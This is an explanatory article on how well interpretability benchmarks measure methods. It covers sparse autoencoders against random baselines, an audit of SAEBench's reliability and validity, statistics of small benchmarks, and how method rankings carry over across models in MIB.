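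An SAE can reconstruct activations well without the right directions because there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 directions out of 3,200. Whatever its dictionary contains, it can usually find a combination that comes close to a given activation. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this with real data, where an SAE with 1,024 fixed random directions, 16 of them active at a time, explained 78% of the variance in one set of embeddings. The first 16 principal components, the best fixed set of 16 directions for this purpose, explained 70%.

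TopK, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features in the synthetic test. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit, whereas BatchTopK enforces the limit only on average over a batch. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs did not fail for lack of information.

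In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK also recovered features best when Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka did worst there, although it had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, which used different training settings and a different measure of recovery.

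Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension for their synthetic test because SAEs for real models often have about 32 latents per dimension. But the test is harder than this ratio makes it appear. By the approximation √(ln N / D), the closest neighbours overlap about four times as much among 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions as among 73,728 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The test shows that an SAE can have high explained variance and still find almost none of the features, but not how often this happens in a wide network.

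### Random baselines on real models

For real models, where nobody knows the features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had random parts:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but can adjust them slightly, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
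- The frozen encoder has random weights, so the pattern that activates each latent is random. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They trained these on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three random starts for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with 160 latents active at a time. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. "Editing" is the RAVEL score, and a method that changes nothing can score 0.5.

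| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also ran an automated interpretability test on 200 latents from each version. Predictions based on the descriptions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing.

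Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, and that the usual scores are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second claim is well supported. If an SAE with random directions scores 0.69 on probing, a trained SAE's score of 0.72 doesn't prove that training found the right directions. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept such as "French text" by chance.

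The word "match" is less accurate. The best baseline differs from measure to measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but barely beats doing nothing on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on editing and is weaker on probing. The fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 of the paper's comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three random starts per version, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no difference.

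The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can be useful without matching exactly. If r is its starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to r, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. Editing scores fell as the constraint tightened, from 0.728 at a minimum similarity of 0.8 to 0.712 at 0.9 and 0.681 at 0.95. A completely frozen decoder with the same type of random start scored 0.562. The first drops are small compared with the noise, but the overall pattern suggests that learned directions contribute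 to editing.

Soft-frozen latents get good descriptions for a similar reason. A description predicts when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was trained freely. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the interpretability score did detect randomness in the part of the SAE it measures.

At the other two layers, the editing comparison shows very little about whether training helped, because none of the SAEs edited the model successfully. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52, on a test where doing nothing can earn 0.5.

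Later papers draw different lessons. Noël takes these results and other criticisms of SAE benchmarks as evidence that current tools cannot distinguish a trained dictionary from a matched baseline. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, conclude that random dictionaries come close to trained ones on several indirect measures but do worse when researchers use a few latents to control behaviour on a specific task. The study of Earth embeddings used the frozen decoder as a baseline and found that trained SAEs reconstructed better at every level of sparsity. On one of its two datasets, they left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% for the baseline, so the baseline can reveal a large effect of training where one exists. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

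### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also train the SAE as usual, but on an untrained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can have a latent that fires on "Tuesday". That latent is easy to describe, but the description concerns the text and not anything the network learned.

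Repeating the training may help to tell the cases apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, but SAEs with different random starts did not learn the same latents. This test is only a partial solution, though, because SAEs trained on real models often learn different features too. Noël cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

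Board games provide a clearer test because the rules determine what a model needs to represent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen, Wright and others tried to reconstruct board positions from the SAE latents of a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained network and 0.01 on a random one, while linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98. A high score on this test therefore depends on what the network learned, and the probes' higher score shows that the SAEs missed some of it.

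Some scores in the chess experiment were also misleading. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the latents still scored 0.52. When the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, which are known in advance, the score fell to 0.01. Probes for the right to castle scored 0.89 on a random network, because that right depends partly on how many moves the players have made. A biographical benchmark needs the same care with common answers such as New York.

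### More than one correct explanation

Benchmarks with a built-in answer usually assume that only one answer is correct. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One can describe XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and both descriptions give the right output for all four combinations of inputs.

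Méloux and colleagues found such ambiguity at every stage. Several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one fitted, and the same algorithm could fit several sets of activations. Their explanations met the field's usual standards, so the ambiguity did not come from careless testing.

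A method can therefore disagree with the answer key of a benchmark such as InterpBench without being wrong, because it might report a different circuit that works equally well. Gupta and colleagues reduce this risk with strict training. A fairer scoring rule would also test any alternative circuit with the same interventions and accept it if it passes. This is less of a problem for SynthSAEBench, because its builders chose the directions themselves.

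Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when a method may translate between activations and concepts without restriction. Such a translation is called an alignment map. In Ada's case, the map would turn an activation into a value such as "relation = birth city". A researcher could then change the value to "work city", and the map would turn the result back into an activation. The usual score is the share of such changes after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts.

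"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. Different inputs usually produce different activations, so a powerful enough map can identify the input, compute the required answer itself, and select an activation that makes the network produce it. In the paper's experiments, maps for randomly initialised language models reached 100% on the indirect object identification task, in which Mary and John go to the store. Those models could not do the task, so all the structure was in the map.

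Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions, which makes this kind of cheating much harder. But if the model doesn't represent its concepts linearly, a correct explanation could fail the test. Benchmarks that let entrants submit their own maps, as in the BlackboxNLP contest, therefore need to limit how complex a map can be. They should also run every submission on an untrained network, where a good score would show that the map itself is producing the result.

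### Controls for a small benchmark

A benchmark with six relations is small enough to include controls for each of these problems:

| Control | What a good score might otherwise mean |
|---|---|
| Score each held-out template separately, with words for both relations in every question | The method detects wording |
| Assign random relations to whole training templates and retrain | The probe can fit any labels |
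| Repeat the procedure on an untrained network of the same size | The text gives away the answer |
| Replace the method's directions, then its encoder, with random ones, keeping the number of latents the same | The other parts of the method, or a search among many latents, produced the score |
| Intervene at a fixed position and compare with random directions of the same length | Any strong push changes the answer |
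| Record the score for doing nothing | The scale makes failure look like partial success |

When researchers know the true features, they can also test a measure on a method that is correct by construction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does this with an SAE whose latents are the known directions and fire exactly when they should. If this SAE scores poorly, the measure is flawed.

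A GPT-2 that has learned facts about invented people can also be compared with the same model before it learned them. The earlier model was trained on many sentences containing "born" and "works", but none about Ada. If a probe for the relation does equally well on both models, it is detecting something GPT-2 learned from ordinary text, and its accuracy is no evidence about how the model stores Ada's biography. A swap from "birth city" to "university" should work only in the later model, because the earlier one has no information about which university Ada attended.

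A model could pass the swap test even if it doesn't normally use the direction, so researchers also need to test it on ordinary questions. Without any intervention, the activation should lie further along the "university" direction when the question is about Ada's university, including in held-out wordings. Removing that component should make the model worse at answering such questions without affecting its answers about her birth city.

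## Can the benchmark tell a better method from a worse one?

Researchers also use benchmarks to choose between methods. If method A scores 0.82 and method B scores 0.80, a researcher can conclude that A is better only if the benchmark is reliable and valid. A benchmark is reliable if the same method gets nearly the same score when someone repeats the test, and valid if methods with higher scores have more of the quality it is meant to measure.

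A benchmark can be reliable without being valid, or the reverse. Ranking methods by the number of letters in their names would give the same result every time, but it wouldn't measure how good the methods are. If a valid score varied by 0.05 between runs, A would come out ahead of B on average, but a researcher who ran the test once could easily pick the wrong method. Averaging many runs would fix that problem, but it wouldn't make an invalid score valid.

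### An audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tries to check both properties for SAEBench, the suite SAE developers commonly use to compare designs. Its author, David Chanin, helped build both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, the set of artificial activations he used for the check.

He tested six of the suite's evaluations. Two are versions of sparse probing, in which a classifier sees only a few latents. The original uses 5 datasets. The newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and sets the penalty on each classifier's weights by cross-validation, trying several values on examples set aside for the purpose. He also tested automated interpretability and RAVEL. The last two evaluations remove latents.

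Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether a few latents carry one concept without carrying similar ones. Researchers train a probe for each of four professions. To score "nurse", they find the N latents whose removal most damages the nurse probe, set them to zero, and compare how much accuracy each probe loses. If the nurse probe loses 25 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.20.

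Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that researchers have biased on purpose. They might train it to separate professors from nurses using texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it can rely on gender. They then remove the N latents most associated with gender and test the probe on a balanced set of texts. The score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

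If the biased probe scores 70%, an unbiased one scores 90%, and removal raises the biased probe to 75%, the SCR score is 5/20 = 0.25. The standard setting for both measures is N = 10, although SAEBench also reports results for N from 2 to 500.

### Repeating the evaluation

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Since the SAE stayed the same, any change in its score was noise. He then calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 5% level:

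|A − B| > 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The √2 is there because both SAEs' scores are noisy, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
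| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high for a single run of each to show that it was better. The noise followed a similar pattern on three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama-3.1-8B.

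RAVEL's final score looks steadier than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Each of these had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001, so the two scores must have moved in opposite directions from run to run and almost cancelled out.

### Repeating the training

A developer who proposes a new SAE design also needs to know whether its advantage would appear again in another training run. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested parts of the dictionary they used at each training step. He trained each variant from three random starts and evaluated it repeatedly during training. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variance came from the choice of variant, how much from the random start and how much from when the score was measured.

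The choice of variant explained over 20% of the variance in only seven scores. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven were basic statistics such as reconstruction error. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's final score. On both SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant scored highest for each of the three random starts. This is weak evidence on its own, because a score that was pure noise would also produce three different winners three times in eight.

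These results show that a single training run isn't enough for such a comparison, but they don't prove that the other 27 scores are poor. Nobody knows whether the four variants differ in anything except reconstruction. If their latents are equally good, a valid score shouldn't separate them.

Chanin also trained four SAEs that differed more clearly from one another, ran the training for longer, and tracked their scores. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on. At the standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four. He takes this as a sign of a bad measure, since it implies that training makes an SAE worse. This assumes that longer training improves the latents, which nobody can check directly on Gemma. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score all improved over the same period, which supports the assumption.

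### Comparing the scores with known features

To test validity, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, so he trained 35 on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He then rebuilt three kinds of test with the known features as concepts. A sparse-probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both firing. Four sibling features from one tree replaced the four professions in TPP, and two features from different trees replaced profession and gender in SCR. He could not test automated interpretability this way because it needs readable text, or RAVEL because it needs a language model.

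He used the Spearman correlation to compare each test's ranking of the SAEs with their true rankings. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The true rankings came from SynthSAEBench's two scores, one for finding the right directions and one for firing at the right times.

| Measure | Latents used or removed | Correlation with directions | Correlation with firing |
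|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks the quality of the directions reasonably well, but TPP at its standard setting doesn't track it at all. TPP's correlation was higher, at +0.42, when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, which suggests that TPP responds to something other than feature recovery.

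SCR appears to rank SAEs reasonably well at its standard setting, but it is misleading when 500 latents are removed. Even at the standard setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and the correlation doesn't reveal this fault. This is plausibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for a feature, so removing ten latents also deletes nine other features that the probe may need. Removing 500 does far more damage. A worse SAE that spreads the feature over many latents would lose less.

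Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation varied between +0.90 and −0.10 when he changed how the artificial features fired, a difference he considers too large to be chance. This evidence is less convincing than the perfect SAE's low rank, because each correlation was computed from only five trained SAEs. Two unrelated rankings of five items often have a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction.

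### Which measures to keep

Chanin advises developers to keep reporting reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score. He recommends dropping TPP, SCR and RAVEL's two component scores. He considers sae-probes the most dependable of the measures that test latents, and he suggests that other tests should use more datasets and cross-validation, as sae-probes does.

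There is a strong case for avoiding TPP, which is noisy and failed the comparison with known features. The evidence for the measures he keeps is uneven. Automated interpretability and RAVEL passed reliability tests, but he had no known features to check their validity against. Sparse probing passed a validity test, but only on one family of artificial data.

Another of his experiments shows a fault that the recommended measures can miss. He shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma, so that every latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction into the activation. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and both sparse probing scores changed by at most 0.001. These measures depend only on when latents fire, so they cannot detect a scrambled decoder. SCR dropped from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. A developer who drops SCR and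 TPP therefore needs RAVEL or the reconstruction error to catch this fault.

Experiments on artificial activations are also quicker to repeat. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on SynthSAEBench in 15 to 20 minutes, while each Matryoshka variant on Gemma took about three hours. For most designs, the scores barely varied across five random starts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose developing designs on artificial data and then confirming the promising ones on real models. But a ranking with little noise can still change in another study. The Matryoshka design came first in their experiments and last in those of Korznikov and colleagues.

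### Six relations or five hundred concepts

Repeating a test on the same datasets shows how much the score varies on those datasets, but not whether different datasets would rank the methods in the same order. For a claim about concepts in general, the relevant sample size is the number of concepts.

Suppose A and B are equally good, so that each is equally likely to win on any given relation. The chance that one of them wins on all six is

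2 × (1/2)⁶ = 2/64 ≈ 0.031

This is the two-sided p-value of the sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size. The chance that one of them wins on at least five of six is

2 × (6 + 1)/64 = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

With six relations, a method must win on all six to pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With five, winning on all of them would not be enough, since 2/32 is about 0.063. Even if A wins on all six, the result is compatible, at the 95% level, with A winning on only 54% of all concepts, since 0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025.

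With 500 independent concepts, the margin of error for a win rate near one half is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points either way. A researcher could therefore detect that A wins on 55% of concepts, which would be hopeless with six.

Adding questions doesn't solve the problem. A thousand questions about six relations remain six relations if the claim is about concepts in general, because questions about the same relation tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

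n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of questions, m is the number per relation, and r is the correlation between results for the same relation. For 1,000 questions, m is about 167. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 12, and if r is 1, it is 6.

The extra questions do help if the claim is only about these six relations. A hospital that needs a detector for six particular diagnoses doesn't need to know how well the method would do on a seventh. Even then, the questions have to vary in more than the name inserted into a template.

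A small benchmark can also reveal large effects. Yang and colleagues trained their slots with and without a penalty for overlapping with the SAE's other latents. At the best strength for each version, the swap test succeeded 84.7% of the time with the penalty and 4.6% without it. Six relations are enough to show that the penalty matters on this task, but would not be enough to choose between two penalties that scored 84% and 86%.

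### Twelve held-out wordings

The number of question templates limits precision in the same way. Yang and colleagues held out two templates for each of their six relations, 12 in all, so failing on every question from one template would lower the score by 8.3 percentage points if the templates have equal weight. At the layer where the method worked best, the right slot was the most active one for 91.2% of questions from held-out templates. One failed template could account for nearly all of the 8.8-point shortfall, or the errors could be spread across all 12. The study does not report errors by template.

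The two possibilities would call for different responses, and a list of 12 accuracies would show which is correct. One held-out question about work city is "In which city is [name] employed?", which begins much like a training question about birth city, "In what city was [name] born?" If every error came from this held-out question, the slots would have a specific weakness that a few more training templates might fix. If the errors depended on the names instead, new templates might not help.

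Two methods whose held-out scores differ by less than 8.3 points may therefore differ on only one sentence. Writing ten more templates per relation would distinguish them better than inserting another 10,000 names.

### Errors that more concepts do not remove

Large benchmarks have the opposite weakness. The average squared error of a score is

bias² + variance/n

where n is the number of independent concepts. Adding concepts shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

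Suppose methods A and B are equally good at steering a model, but A produces longer answers and the judge slightly prefers them, so A wins on 55% of concepts. With six concepts, the result would probably be inconclusive. With 500, the 95% interval would run from about 50.6% to 59.4%, and the researcher would report that A is better. With 16,000, it would run from about 54.2% to 55.8%, and the wrong conclusion would look almost certain.

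Label errors have the same effect. If the model that labels the texts marks every use of the word "bank" as "finance", including river banks, a method that detects the word will beat one that detects the concept. Adding more concepts won't correct this if the labeller makes the same kind of mistake on each. Random mistakes distort the ranking less because they lower both methods' scores.

A template benchmark can also be biased, for example when one word gives away the relation. But Yang and colleagues used only 24 templates, which a person can read in a few minutes. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of generated passages, so researchers can instead check a random sample by hand and recalculate the ranking with a different judge, or with answers cut to the same length.

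The 4.4-point calculation also holds only if the 500 concepts are independent. If many are closely related, such as a dozen kinds of programming error, the effective number of concepts is smaller.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test can't separate two methods that both get nearly everything right. In Chanin's synthetic test, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features when the classifier could use 16 latents, although their scores for finding the right directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Limiting the classifier to one latent made the test harder and more informative, raising the correlation between the classifier scores and the direction scores from 0.49 to 0.70.

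Small benchmarks are especially prone to ceiling effects because their concepts are easy. At the best layer, Yang and colleagues' slots were right for every test question whose wording had appeared in training, so a rival method could at most tie. In a second task, which combined two relations in one question, both the slots and an ordinary linear probe identified the relations almost perfectly. The slots still did better in the swap test, a difference that the accuracy scores had not shown.

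However, the scores there were close to zero. The best swap success was about 8%, compared with less than 3% for an ordinary SAE. When scores are this low, two methods may look alike because neither works.

When methods score at the maximum, researchers can often lower the scores without adding concepts by using closer pairs of relations, giving each method fewer training examples, or limiting it to one latent. They can also record the margin by which the right slot's activation exceeds the next highest. Two methods with perfect accuracy may have very different margins, and the one with the smaller margin is more likely to fail when the wording changes. Margins are comparable only if both methods use the same scale, since doubling every activation doubles the margin.

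### Choosing after seeing the results

A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best one gives luck a chance to help. Suppose a probe has a 90% chance of reading each of 12 templates correctly at any given layer. The chance that it reads all of them at one layer is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. GPT-2 has 12 layers. If the errors at different layers were independent, the chance of a perfect score at one or more of them would be

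1 − (1 − 0.28)¹² ≈ 0.98

The researcher could then almost always report a layer with 100% accuracy for a probe whose true accuracy is 90%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the best score still tends to be too high.

In their swap test, Yang and colleagues tried 12 intervention strengths, chose the one with the highest success rate at each layer, and compared the layers on the same test questions. Luck probably had little effect on their main result. At layer 6, the success rate was 54% at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. With 1,000 examples, random variation between questions would change such rates by only a few percentage points. Choosing the best strength this way would matter more if two methods had similar success rates, or if one had been tried at 12 strengths and the other at only one.

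Tuning on the test concepts has the same effect and is harder to see. Each time a developer looks at the score for "work city" and adjusts the training, the method fits the benchmark a little better, and nobody counts the attempts. Yang and colleagues say they used standard training settings and didn't tune them to improve the reported scores. Rankings also become less reliable when developers tune their own method carefully and run the others with default settings. For example, the simple steering vector that finished last on AxBench did far better once somebody tuned it properly.

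The usual protection is to choose settings on one set of concepts and report results on another, but six relations leave little to set aside. Researchers can instead choose the layer and strength using five relations, score the sixth with those settings, and repeat until each relation has been scored once. Every reported score then comes from a relation that was not used to choose the settings. Each method should also get the same number of tries. Researchers can do the same rotation with the held-out templates. Rotating adds almost no computation for a model as small as GPT-2, because the researchers have already computed the results for every layer and strength and only have to select from them differently.

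## Do results on small benchmarks carry over to large models?

Most researchers who test a probe or an SAE on GPT-2 want to learn how the method would do on the much larger models people use. They may want to draw any of three conclusions, some safer than others: that a method that fails on a small benchmark will also fail on a large model, that a method that succeeds will also succeed, or that the better of two methods will still be better.

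### Why failures carry over better than successes

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose 30% of new methods would work on a large model, and 95% of those pass a small, easy benchmark. Of the methods that would not work, 60% pass too, because the benchmark is easy. If a method fails the benchmark, the chance that it would work on the large model is

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.05

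If it passes, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40

A failure lowers the estimate from 30% to 5%, while a success raises it only to 40%. A success would be stronger evidence if the test were harder. If only 10% of the bad methods passed, a success would raise the estimate to 80%.

Failures are so informative here because good methods almost always pass. If good methods passed only 60% of the time, as often as bad ones, a failure would leave the estimate at 30%. Good methods may fail more often when they rely on regularities that only natural data has. SAEs, for example, rely on each activation containing only a few of a model's many features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied SAEs to a small transformer that plays Othello and found that many more features were active at once than in language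 models. In some late layers, the average came close to 128, the number of dimensions in the model's activations. An SAE that did badly there might still do well on ordinary text.

### MIB's five models

MIB provides the most direct evidence on whether rankings carry over, because Mueller and colleagues ran many of the same methods on models of very different sizes. Four are ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The fifth is a network they trained using InterpBench's method to follow a known circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

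| Task | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions |
| Colours | The prompt states that a box is brown, then asks for its colour with four options | 110 |
| School science | "How does a tiger get stripes?" with four options | 2,251 easy, 1,119 hard |

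Templates generate the first three tasks, while the science questions come from an existing collection. GPT-2 completes 92% of the sentences about names correctly but scores at most 10% on each of the other tasks. On those tasks, GPT-2 has no successful behaviour to explain, so experiments on it can't predict how well a method would explain a larger model's behaviour.

MIB has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find a particular intermediate variable that a model uses to reach its answer. Researchers can enter their own methods in both, and the organisers score them on a private test set. For the names task, this set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data.

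### Finding circuits

To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with activations from an altered prompt, for example one in which a third person, Bob, gives the apple. They then calculate its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the network scores the right answer than a wrong one. N is the whole network, C is the proposed circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for N, 0 for ∅ and 3 for C, f is 0.75.

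Since f depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, MIB measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One score is the area under this curve, which is high for circuits that help the model answer correctly. The other, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. It penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the whole network, and 0 is the best value.

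They know the true circuit of the InterpBench network, so they instead score methods on it with AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others.

Exact patching replaces the activation on one connection at a time and records the effect. The slope methods, such as edge attribution patching, estimate this effect from gradients, with or without averaging. Two of them score whole components instead of single connections. Information flow routes compare vectors inside the network without any intervention, and the learned mask is trained to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. These are the results on the names task, with circuit–model distance for the four ordinary models:

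| Method | InterpBench network (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Slope, values from an altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Slope, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Slope, optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Averaged slope, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
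| Averaged slope, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Whole components, slope | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Whole components, averaged slope | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The gaps are for methods that need too much time or memory on larger models.

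Mueller and colleagues do not report rank correlations, but their scores are enough to calculate them. Across the ten methods, leaving out the random scores, the Spearman correlation between scores on the InterpBench network and scores on GPT-2 is about zero. It is 0.65 between the InterpBench network and Qwen, and 0.47 between GPT-2 and Qwen.

Exact patching strongly affects these figures. It came first on GPT-2, ninth on Qwen and last on the InterpBench network, where it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of this. Excluding exact patching raises the correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen to 0.89, but the InterpBench network's correlations are still only 0.35 with GPT-2 and 0.58 with Qwen.

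Seven methods have scores for all five models. Across these methods, the scores for any two ordinary models have a correlation of at least 0.93, although Llama has almost 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Scores for the InterpBench network have correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 with those for the ordinary models. On this task, the ranking of methods carried over well from a small ordinary model to larger ones, but less well from an artificial network to ordinary models.

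The results on the artificial InterpBench network may differ because it is scored with AUROC, rather than because it is artificial. GPT-2 is scored with circuit–model distance, which uses activations from altered prompts. This favours methods that used the same kind of replacement to find the circuit, as Mueller and colleagues expected. On GPT-2, the slope method's distance was 0.03 with values from altered prompts and 0.29 with average values. AUROC gives no such advantage, and on the InterpBench network the version with average values did slightly better.

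The InterpBench scores may also be too close together to rank the methods reliably. Seven of the ten lie between 0.71 and 0.81, and the random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so chance can apparently move a result by several hundredths. Measuring circuit–model distance on the InterpBench network as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the score.

Changing the task can also change which method is best, even on the same model. On Llama, the simple slope method and the version that averages over activations both scored a near-perfect 0.01 on the templated names task (lower is better), so that task did not show a difference between them. On the easy science questions they scored 0.11 and 0.30, and on the hard ones 0.18 and 0.37. No method scored better than 0.18 on the hard questions, so the near-perfect results on templates did not carry over to them.

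### Finding variables

MIB's other track starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For example, a model might solve 17 + 25 by adding 7 and 5, carrying a one, and adding it to the tens. To test whether a method has correctly located the carry, a researcher can replace the value at that location with the value from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the location is correct, the answer to 17 + 25 should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such interventions that give the predicted answer.

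Mueller and colleagues tested Distributed Alignment Search, the method of learned directions that also appears in RAVEL. They compared it with methods that only select which parts of an existing representation to swap. Those parts may be single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE latents. They also tried swapping the whole activation. The table gives averages across Llama's layers, with the best layer in brackets:

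| What the method swaps | Answer to a science question | Position of that answer | Carried one | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Selected neurons | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected SAE latents | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
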